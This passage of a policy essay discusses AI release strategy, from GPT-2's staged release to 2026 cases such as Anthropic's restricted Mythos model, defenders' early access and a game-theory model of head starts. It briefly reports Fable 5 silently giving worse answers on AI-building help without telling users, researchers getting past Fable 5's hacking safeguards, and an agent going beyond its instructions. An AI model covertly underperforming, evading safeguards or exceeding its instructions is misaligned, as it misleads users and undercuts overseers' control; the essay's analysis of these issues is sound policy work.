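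This evidence supports giving strong generators to defenders, but not necessarily to everyone. The Grover team did roughly that. Rowan Zellers explained in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that the team published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied. OpenAI's detector also weakens the claim that detection requires the generator itself, since the company built it from a different language model, RoBERTa, and still reached about 95% accuracy. The two teams tested on different kinds of text, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

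Zellers put the cost of training the largest Grover model at $35,000, and Howard guessed that a copy of GPT-2 would cost $100,000. Either sum would be trivial for a government that wanted to flood an election with propaganda, but might not be for a volunteer group building detectors. Howard considered this the main drawback of OpenAI's decision to withhold the model and the extra time to prepare its main benefit, and he said he did not know which was greater.

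If OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2, that may be because the warning worked or because the model was never very dangerous. The second looks more likely, since Gokaslan and Cohen's copy had been public for more than two months when OpenAI published its final report. Zellers had argued at the time that existing generators were too poor and too hard to steer to do significant damage. Still, as Zelikman pointed out, being wrong about a low-stakes model does little harm.

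### The norms that followed

OpenAI had mainly hoped to start a discussion about when researchers should publish dangerous work. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the debate that followed the most attention-grabbing in AI governance of 2019. People who worked on policy mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision, while many machine-learning researchers saw it as a bid for publicity and a threat to open science. According to CSET, the field agreed on no firm norms that year.

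Hugging Face, the Allen Institute and the start-up AI21 Labs copied the practice in 2019, each holding back its largest text generator, and the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits, began a project on publication norms. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the engineer Chip Huyen said that staging did little in this case, because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it set a precedent. Her judgment has held up fairly well. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, cared most about setting that precedent. He said people would need past examples to handle high-stakes research well, and if none existed, someone had to create them.

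A later Stanford-led report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), suggested that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing their access if they published unflattering results. Outside evaluators still had that fear in 2026. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or even years, and that there is no agreed time frame for the stages of a release. It also reports that Stability AI began to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages in 2022, and that someone leaked the weights 12 days after the first hosted version appeared.

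### The official response to Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years after GPT-2, a lab again announced a model that it would not sell to the public. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user asked. It gave the model to a small group of companies so that they could repair important software first. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, when Anthropic announced the model, it made wider access conditional on good enough safeguards. The public had nine weeks' notice before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the first model of this class for ordinary customers, on June 9.

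This warning suited the idea of responsible disclosure much better than the one about GPT-2. The owners of flawed software can repair it, and banks and power companies employ people to install the repairs. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model, so outsiders could learn more than the developer chose to tell them. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones and found its clearest gains in multi-step simulated attacks.

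Financial officials were the first to respond to the announcement. That day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. By that Friday, the Bank of Canada had met with Canada's major lenders about Mythos. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, at the request of the governor of the Bank of England.

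On May 15 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the British Treasury said in a joint statement that current AI models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could do in a cyberattack, and work faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. The statement created no new legal duties. Baker McKenzie, in *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), interprets it as a signal of how regulators will apply the existing rules on governance and resilience. After an attack, supervisors might be less forgiving of a bank that had ignored the statement.

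Officials in Washington and Ottawa were discussing Mythos by name within days of the announcement, so the model clearly prompted those meetings. The public announcement may have mattered less to the Americans than what came before it. Anthropic had already talked to US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, and a meeting on the day of the announcement suggests that the Treasury was acting on more than a press release. The meeting was also easier to arrange because many of the bankers were in Washington for another event. Private briefings alone might have led to the same meeting, but the public would have known even less about it.

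British regulators would probably have issued a similar warning during 2026 without Anthropic's announcement, though the announcement seems to have made it earlier and more urgent. AISI had been measuring hacking ability since 2023 and had twice shortened its estimate of how long that ability takes to double. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* gives the figures as eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview then beat even the faster trend, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

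Lawmakers changed much less in those nine weeks. In a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that policy moves far more slowly than AI. He called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models for dangers in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block the release of any model that failed. President Trump had by then issued an executive order on AI, which Amodei welcomed as an incremental step, though he thought policymakers' early actions lagged at least a year behind the technology. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, judged that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

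It is also unclear whether the discussion affected the launch. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in April that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". That would have given the government a say in when the model was released. But Anthropic's own condition concerned its safeguards, which it could judge for itself. The US government used its most forceful measure, an export-control directive that cut off access, three days after the June launch. Nine weeks of notice had not produced a settlement that both sides could rely on.

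The warning reached the people who needed to prepare, and many of them could act on it. Whether they acted in time depends on how many flaws they fixed before attackers had similar tools. The warning did less for the wider public. Most people could not try the model or check the claims about it, and bank supervisors did most of the responding.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI has moved away from its caution of 2019 towards the view that people learn about a technology by using it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, argued in a February 2023 essay on the company's plans for artificial general intelligence that releasing successive models "gives people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening". He wrote that this lets them experience the benefits and downsides for themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place "while the stakes are relatively low". In a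 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI contrasted this approach with its handling of GPT-2. It had once expected powerful AI to arrive in a single leap, and thought a lab could practise for that only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. It now expected a series of smaller steps, each teaching the lab how to make the next one safe.

ChatGPT is the best evidence for this view. When OpenAI launched it on November 30, 2022, developers had been able to pay for closely related models for months and researchers had been publishing warnings about language models for years, but few people outside the field had paid attention. Within six months, teachers were rewriting assignments, Italy's privacy regulator had temporarily blocked the service, thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training larger models, and Altman had testified before the US Senate. No staged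 release of a research model had come close to this effect. Howard had noticed in 2019 that specialists had been warning about generated text for some time, but that people tend not to take a danger seriously until they can see it happening.

A lab cannot invite useful discussion of problems that nobody has thought of, and general use often reveals such problems. For example, Anthropic had limited Fable 5's help with building advanced AI by making its answers worse without telling the user. Nine weeks of public discussion about hacking had not brought up this issue, but after the launch researchers found it outrageous, and one policy analyst called it "shockingly hostile". *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic quickly changed the limit so that the model either refuses or hands the request to a weaker model, and tells the user which.

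The strongest version of this view is that early release is itself the warning, and a more honest one than a developer's list of fears. Customers can check it for themselves, it reaches people who never read technical reports, and it corrects exaggeration as readily as complacency. Withholding a model until society is ready may also be self-defeating if society can only get ready by being exposed to it. And the longer a lab keeps its models secret, the larger the jump in capability the public will eventually face.

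The response to Mythos is a problem for this position. Hardly anyone could use the model, yet within a week central bankers on both sides of the Atlantic were acting or preparing to act. Officials apparently need a credible demonstration more than they need access to the model, at least when the danger is specific and they have experts to assess it. Releasing ChatGPT may have been necessary to interest the general public, but a bank can start replacing old software without the public having access to a new model. A lab can also warn the public first and still deploy iteratively. Miles Brundage, who worked on GPT-2's release, objected to OpenAI's 2025 account for this reason. The company had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each stage, which he considered iterative deployment already.

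Critics also reply that discussion after release may come too late to affect much. Microsoft and Google both announced rival chatbots in the first full week of February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. By the time Altman testified in the middle of May and senators asked whether AI companies should need a licence, several of the largest companies in the world had promised their shareholders new products. People were free to discuss the technology by then, but going slowly had become much harder. On this view, iterative deployment gives society time to adapt to a race between AI companies, but little chance to decide whether that race should happen.

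However, a warning can set off the same race. By August 2019, NVIDIA had trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters, while OpenAI was still withholding its own 1.5-billion-parameter model. Competitors only need to learn that something is possible and valuable, and they can learn that from an announcement as well as from a product, although ChatGPT's release also proved that the public wanted it.

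## Giving defenders access first

A lab that finds a dangerous ability in its new model can warn the people at risk and let them use the model first. Restricted release suits computer security because attackers and defenders both begin by looking for flaws in software. For example, the company behind a hospital's record system could use the new model to find flaws in its code, fix them, and send its customers the fix, known as a patch. An attacker who got a comparable model six months later would then find fewer ways into the system.

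Early access helps defenders only with the flaws they fix before attackers catch up. Fixing a flaw means finding it, confirming that it is real, writing a patch, testing it and getting users to install it. A better model greatly speeds up finding flaws but speeds up the later steps much less.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had worried bank regulators in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them were to use the model for defence, on their own code and on open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use,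 gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days. The first general release of such a model came nine weeks after the announcement, but many partners had a longer head start because they had already been using the model for several weeks.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. In October the company moved the members into a larger programme, with three levels of access, that security teams can apply to join. The current restricted model is open only to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists. Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days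 by default to look for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

In a May 22 progress report, Anthropic wrote that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla employs the engineers who repair Firefox, so it could act on each discovery straight away.

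### Far more reports than repairs

Open-source projects have had a harder time. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them itself and reports what it finds to their maintainers. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved the May totals from Anthropic's public dashboard. Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals, which cover all its models.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
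|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from roughly 1,500 to 4,500.

These figures probably make the repair effort look worse than it is. Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers publish without an announcement. It also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, often at the maintainers' request, and some of these will be false alarms. Other flaws are real but are in code that an attacker can't normally reach. The figures can also overstate progress, because a patch counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

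Too few people are available to review and repair the flaws that AI models find. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only about one in six of the nearly 38,000 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had flagged, and had confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. In contrast, companies using a weaker, publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were mostly repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Paying more people to review and repair open-source code might therefore protect the public better than giving the same maintainers a stronger model.

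Outsiders have struggled to judge how much the discoveries are worth. The security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that so few flaws had been patched, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he called it a big problem that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. The company has a good reason to withhold them, since a description of an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It now publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding, so anyone can later check that the details it releases match what it recorded at the time. That check shows that Anthropic had recorded the finding by then, but not that the finding matters. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, describes a batch of findings that included three false positives, one harmless bug and one confirmed vulnerability. It also points out that the longer a report waits, the more likely someone else has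 already found the flaw.

### What the public gets afterwards

A general release does not have to end the defenders' advantage. Like their 5.1 successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one underlying model, and only the Glasswing partners got the version without restrictions on hacking. Everyone else got Fable 5, where separate AI systems called classifiers checked requests. If a request concerned hacking, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model answered it instead. Anthropic told users when this happened, and reported that it affected fewer than 5% of sessions. As long as the classifiers work, an attacker with a Fable 5 account gets only the older model's help with hacking.

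Anthropic's public position on whether such safeguards were good enough changed within a week. On June 2, seven days before the launch, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for such a release. In the month before launch, it had doubled the number of staff working on the problem, so the safeguards may simply have become strong enough in the last few days. Testers in an external bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

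Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that export controls cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after the launch because researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders. Some American organisations got it back after two weeks, but partners elsewhere waited longer.

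Google has followed a similar plan on a shorter schedule. On September 2 it opened its Fairwind Program, which gives governments, infrastructure operators and large technology companies early access to its models for security work. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, counted more than 650 partners and wrote of giving them an "adaptation window". Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the terms. Google checks each applicant's background and permits only defensive work and academic research. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams, must track who uses it, and may not share or resell it.

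On September 30 Google began giving these partners its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, in a version without safeguards against hacking. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that the model found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, though Google didn't say whether anyone had patched it. Google made the model generally available on October 13, according to Gulf News' *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon AI for global developers and businesses* (2026).

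Thirteen days is very little time for repairs. The serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds take two weeks to patch on average, and the patches must then be installed. Google's partners may be quicker, since its tools also write patches, but the delay probably helped Google improve its own safeguards more than it helped partners repair flaws. Google was still adjusting those safeguards using early testers' feedback, according to a company statement quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. The public version refuses to write code for attacks, and Google monitors the model's reasoning to stop conversations that turn dangerous, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Vetted defenders kept their special version after October 13, and Google announced that it would admit hundreds more partners. Their head start will therefore last until attackers break the public version's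 safeguards or find an equivalent model elsewhere.

### A model of the head start

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate how long defenders should have a model to themselves. They describe a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first, knowing that the others will respond as well as they can, which economists call a Stackelberg game.

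The lab chooses W, the number of rounds for which only the defender has the new model. If W is zero, both sides get the model at the same time. The lab can also withhold the model from both sides for all 48 rounds of the game.

The defender and the attacker then race over one or more software flaws. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker must find the flaw and turn it into a working attack, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each round, each side attempts one step on one flaw, and is more likely to succeed if it has a better model. After the patch ships, about 11% of the affected systems install it each round, so all of them have it after nine rounds. An attacker with a working attack does one unit of damage per round if nobody has installed the patch, half a unit if half the systems have it, and none once all of them do.

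The attacker's gain is the defender's loss. The lab cares about the defender but also pays for waiting, so its payoff is

U(W) = u(W) − kW,

where u(W) is the defender's expected result (a negative number, mostly made up of damage) and k is the cost to the lab of each round of delay. A round represents seven days. The team chose the installation rate to match industry data, in which companies take about 63 days on average to fix a known flaw.

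Nobody has measured the chance that an attacker or a defender completes a given step in a week, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 estimate it. They had the model play five experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and gave each one benchmark results and the labs' system cards. The average estimates for two successive Anthropic models were as follows.

| Chance of success per week | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
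|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Turning it into an attack | 14% | 26% |
| Writing a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Testing the patch | 29% | 37% |

Average completion times show why a head start helps. A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview and there is only one flaw, the attacker needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks to prepare an attack. The defender needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 weeks to ship a patch, including one week for shipping, so the attacker finishes about three weeks earlier. When both sides had Opus 4.6, the attacker's lead was only a week and a half, so giving both sides the better model makes things worse for the defender. But if the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the attacker needs almost 12 weeks and the defender usually ships first.

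Because the estimates could be wrong, the team varied them at random and solved the game 150 times for each of four steps from one model to the next. Restricted release was the lab's best choice in 80% to 95% of these cases, depending on the step. It did best for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, where the median window was 12 weeks. With two flaws to repair instead of one, the best window for that step was 24 weeks, which made attacks about a fifth less frequent than immediate general release did.

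The 12-week figure depends heavily on k, the loss from a week's delay as a fraction of the damage from a week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw. Landolt and colleagues had no data on k, so they tried a range of values, identified the band in which a window of intermediate length is best, and picked a value inside it, one twentieth. A higher k shortens the window. They therefore present their result as support for restricted release as a strategy, not as a precise duration.

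The range of 80% to 95% also reflects less uncertainty than it seems to, because it only covers disagreement among five roles played by one AI model, GPT-5.1. If GPT-5.1 misjudges how hard it is to test a patch, all five are likely to be wrong in the same direction. The percentages also depend on the game's rules, which give restricted release an important advantage because attackers can't get the new model, or anything as good, until the lab releases it. The game has no rival labs, thieves or open-weight developers, any of whom could end the defenders' head start early.

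Other simplifications may make the game's best window too long or too short. The game assumes that a general release gives attackers the model's full abilities, but Fable 5 and Argon both came with safeguards, so it may exaggerate the need to wait. It also has a single defender who can see the attacker's progress and has at most three flaws to repair. Real maintainers can't see how far attackers have got, and they had thousands of reports outstanding in November. Since the best window doubled when the number of flaws went from one to two, a realistic backlog might call for a longer head start than any lab would accept. The basic argument doesn't depend on these numbers, though. Defenders have more steps to complete than attackers, so they tend to lose when both sides get the same tool on the same day.

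### How long attackers take to catch up

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET and former member of OpenAI's board, used the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first demonstration of a new AI ability and its wide availability. At first only a few rich companies can build a model with the ability, but the cost falls quickly and many others soon can. Toner argued that trying to stop this spread permanently would require very intrusive controls, and that governments and companies should use the buffer to prepare. The buffer exists because others need time to catch up, whether or not a lab restricts its model. By restricting it, the lab avoids cutting the buffer short and gives some defenders a better tool to use in the meantime.

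Defenders' head start lasts roughly until open-weight models catch up, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed by 6 to 7 months in hacking ability. The gap in general ability may be smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put it at about three months. He compared open-weight models with the best closed models available to the public, though, and a restricted model may be further ahead. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

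If Epoch AI's estimate applied to Mythos Preview, the buffer would have run out between early October and early November 2026. The estimate is of an average gap, so it doesn't show that any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by then. But at the start of November, maintainers were known to have patched only 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Glasswing partners repairing their own products have probably done much better, as Mozilla did, though few have published their figures. A 24-week window like the one in the game would just fit into a six-month buffer, but not a three-month one.

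### Where a head start fails

Most organisations never get early access. Anthropic had given it to about 200 by June, and wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced tools. Choosing the makers of widely used software is sensible, because one patch from Microsoft can protect millions of customers, including small ones that could not have used the model, but only if they install it. Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. A school that updates its computers once a term may therefore be in more danger just after a patch is released than before, when nobody knew about the flaw.

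Small organisations need staff more than they need a stronger model. Flynn reports that Google's charitable arm has put $36 million into 35 clinics that give free, hands-on security help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and local utilities. That is less than $30,000 for each organisation helped.

Admitting more defenders makes leaks more likely. Suppose each partner has a one in 1,000 chance per month of losing control of an account. Over six months, the chance of at least one loss is 26% with 50 partners, 70% with 200 and 98% with 650. If the lab notices, it can close a stolen account, which is one purpose of the monitoring and access rules, but it can't recall stolen weights. A lab that wants to include small hospitals and volunteer maintainers has to accept some of this risk, though it can reduce it by giving newcomers a more limited version of the model.

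Giving defenders a head start works much less well against biological weapons. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but vaccines, treatments and better ventilation take months or years to develop and far longer to reach everyone. There are a few exceptions, such as companies that make DNA to order, which could use early access to find and close gaps in the software that screens for dangerous orders. Anthropic also planned to give selected life scientists a version of Fable 5 without its biology safeguards, but mainly to speed up research and the search for new therapies. For most biological dangers, a few months of restricted access would not give defenders enough time to develop and distribute defences. The lab would have to keep its safeguards working for years, and they would protect people only until someone published an equally capable model with open weights.

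## Whether delay mainly serves a lab's reputation

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, which gave some companies time to fix their software. The decision also made Anthropic look responsible and well ahead of its rivals, and some critics think labs delay models mainly to improve their reputation in this way.

### The motives that critics suspect

One possible motive for delay is fear of embarrassment. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's launch, Google employees asked their leaders at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had similar technology. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, replied that the company faced more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. That risk became clear in February 2023, when an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a false claim about a space telescope and Google's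 parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

A lab that fears embarrassment has good reason to test its models for faults that outsiders will notice, such as false or offensive answers. It has less reason to test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon if nobody could trace that help back to the company. OpenAI could have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra to protect its reputation or out of concern for safety, since customers also dislike an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

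Critics have also accused labs of advertising a model's power by calling it too dangerous to release. The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard noted that many academics in the field saw no reason to keep the model private except to generate media hype. He also mentioned that the lead author of a well-known report on malicious uses of AI had since joined OpenAI and was heavily involved in the decision. So at least one of the people responsible had worried about misuse before GPT-2 existed.

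The charge came up again with Mythos. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from December 2026, points out that each of Anthropic's alarms that year came close to a product launch or a financing event. Its author admits being unable to prove that anyone timed them. Anthropic launched products so often in 2026 that a warning on almost any date would have fallen near a launch.

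A warning about a model's abilities can be accurate even if it also advertises the model. The UK AI Security Institute's tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was a step up in hacking ability, and Anthropic could have impressed customers by selling it to them. Amodei wrote on X in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is his own estimate, but that much of a lead would be a lot to give up for publicity.

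Another complaint is that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI already does. In *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, Zitron (2026) criticised Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September with warnings about uncontrollable AI, for never mentioning the suicides and killings in which Zitron says ChatGPT played a part. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has similarly accused Anthropic of neglecting present harms in favour of distant ones, and of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety". These criticisms are more about which harms a lab focuses on than how long it waits to release a model, but a lab could spend months on the risk of biological weapons and do little about everyday harms.

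Some critics suspect that labs want rules that would burden their rivals. A lab that has already waited voluntarily can argue more persuasively that all labs should have to wait. In a dispute covered by Fortune (2026), the investor David Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading AI companies.

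The suspicion has some economic basis. As Tech Trenches argues, a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford compulsory tests, resident evaluators and waiting periods more easily than a small one trying to catch up. But Amodei's proposals cover only companies at or near the frontier. One would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, which would be hardest on a lab that relies heavily on AI for its research, as Anthropic does. However, a rule that slows every leading lab equally also helps the leader stay ahead.

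A lab that lacks the chips to serve a new model to millions of customers, or to begin its next training run, has to wait whether or not it has safety concerns, and it can call the delay a safety measure. Outsiders can rarely check the real reason, because labs don't publish how they use their chips each week.

### Delay as a costly signal

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), researchers at CSET considered how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it goes back on its word. The study describes four ways to create that price:

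- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be awkward to break, such as a promise to test every model.
- **Sunk costs** are built in from the start, as when a company pays for large testing facilities.
- **Instalment costs** fall due later, for example through continued inspections.
- **Reducible costs** come first, but the sender may earn them back. Research that makes a model easier to understand may also produce a better product.

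One of the study's examples of instalment costs is Anthropic's delay in releasing the first version of Claude. Anthropic had the model before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. The researchers, who included Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, wrote that Anthropic had waited until another company offered something similarly capable, giving up possible revenue to avoid encouraging the kind of rush that ChatGPT set off. They considered this a more successful signal than the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4.

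Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports Amodei's view that the delay lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. That loss is evidence of good faith only if Anthropic expected it, and in the summer of 2022 hardly anyone expected a chatbot to become so popular. Anthropic probably thought it was giving up much less. It also had little publicity to gain, because few people had heard of the company or Claude, so it probably didn't delay the release out of vanity. For the same reason, the delay did little to reassure the public at the time.

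Such restraint is also hard to judge later if the lab never wrote down what it promised. In the forum discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call*, nobody could quote Anthropic's supposed promise not to push the frontier forward. Participants disagreed over whether senior staff had privately led people to expect this, and whether Claude 3 Opus had then pushed the frontier forward.

### When a delay is informative

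Suppose, using invented numbers, that each week of delay costs a lab $100 million and that looking careful is worth $400 million to it in customers, recruits and goodwill. A lab indifferent to harm considers only these two amounts. A lab that cares about harm also values the harm prevented by the delay at $500 million, so its total benefit is $900 million before subtracting the weekly cost.

| Length of delay | Cost | Worthwhile for the indifferent lab ($400 million gain)? | Worthwhile for the caring lab ($900 million gain)? |
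|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $200 million | Yes | Yes |
| 6 weeks | $600 million | No | Yes |
| 10 weeks | $1 billion | No | No |

A two-week delay tells an observer nothing about which kind of lab this is, because both would choose it. A six-week delay pays only for the lab that cares. In general, if c is the cost per week, w the number of weeks, R the value of looking careful and H the value the caring lab puts on preventing harm, the delay separates the two labs when

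R < cw < R + H.

With these numbers, that means any delay of four to nine weeks. Refusing to wait ten weeks does not show that a lab is indifferent, because the caring lab would also refuse.

If investors also reward caution, so that looking careful is worth $700 million, a six-week delay is profitable for both labs, and only a delay of more than seven weeks distinguishes them. A lab that expects to gain more from appearing careful therefore has to wait longer to prove that it is sincere.

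Anthropic openly wants caution to be rewarded. Its strategy, which it calls a "race to the top", is to adopt a responsible practice and rely on "market-like forces" to make other companies follow. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei describing how he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei says those companies then usually take more interest in it. If the strategy works, even labs that don't care about safety will adopt the practice, so people will be safer but will no longer be able to tell from it which labs care.

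A signal must also be hard to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists "fakeability", or how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for, among the main problems with signals of good intent. A lab can't easily pretend to withhold a finished model, because customers would notice if it were on sale. It could much more easily pretend to have postponed a training run, because outsiders haven't seen the original plan or the computers.

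### What Anthropic paused in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announcing a six-week delay. Some reports misdescribed what Anthropic was delaying. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treated the six weeks as a delay in releasing the latest model, but the passages it quotes describe separate measures, and the six weeks apply to the start of training for the next model.

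| What Anthropic held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Small-scale research and development |
| General release of some new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers are good enough | Sales of models already released |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it tested the model further and improved its monitoring and controls | Limited internal use |
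| Use of new frontier models in research to make later ones more capable | 14 days after training, as an experiment | Safety and security research |

StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation of the training delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI.

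Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was transferring more than 100 others. The company had begun to require tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive models.

None of this took a product off the market. Scripps News noted that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out on November 9.

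The training delay wasn't entirely news either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes what appears to be the same delay in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26. The company told prospective investors it had put off pretraining for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, and warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Anthropic had tied its hands, in CSET's terms, and the disclosure is better evidence than the essay that the delay was real.

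### What the delay cost

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the delay hurt the company. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old accounted for over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Suppose that this growth came entirely from new models and that the delay set Anthropic's whole schedule back by six weeks. At that rate, revenue grows by about 19% in six weeks, so the delay would reduce revenue in a $16.8 billion quarter by roughly $2.6 billion. The loss would recur until Anthropic caught up. The real figure may be far smaller, because the company can improve and sell its existing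 models in the meantime, and better preparation may save time later.

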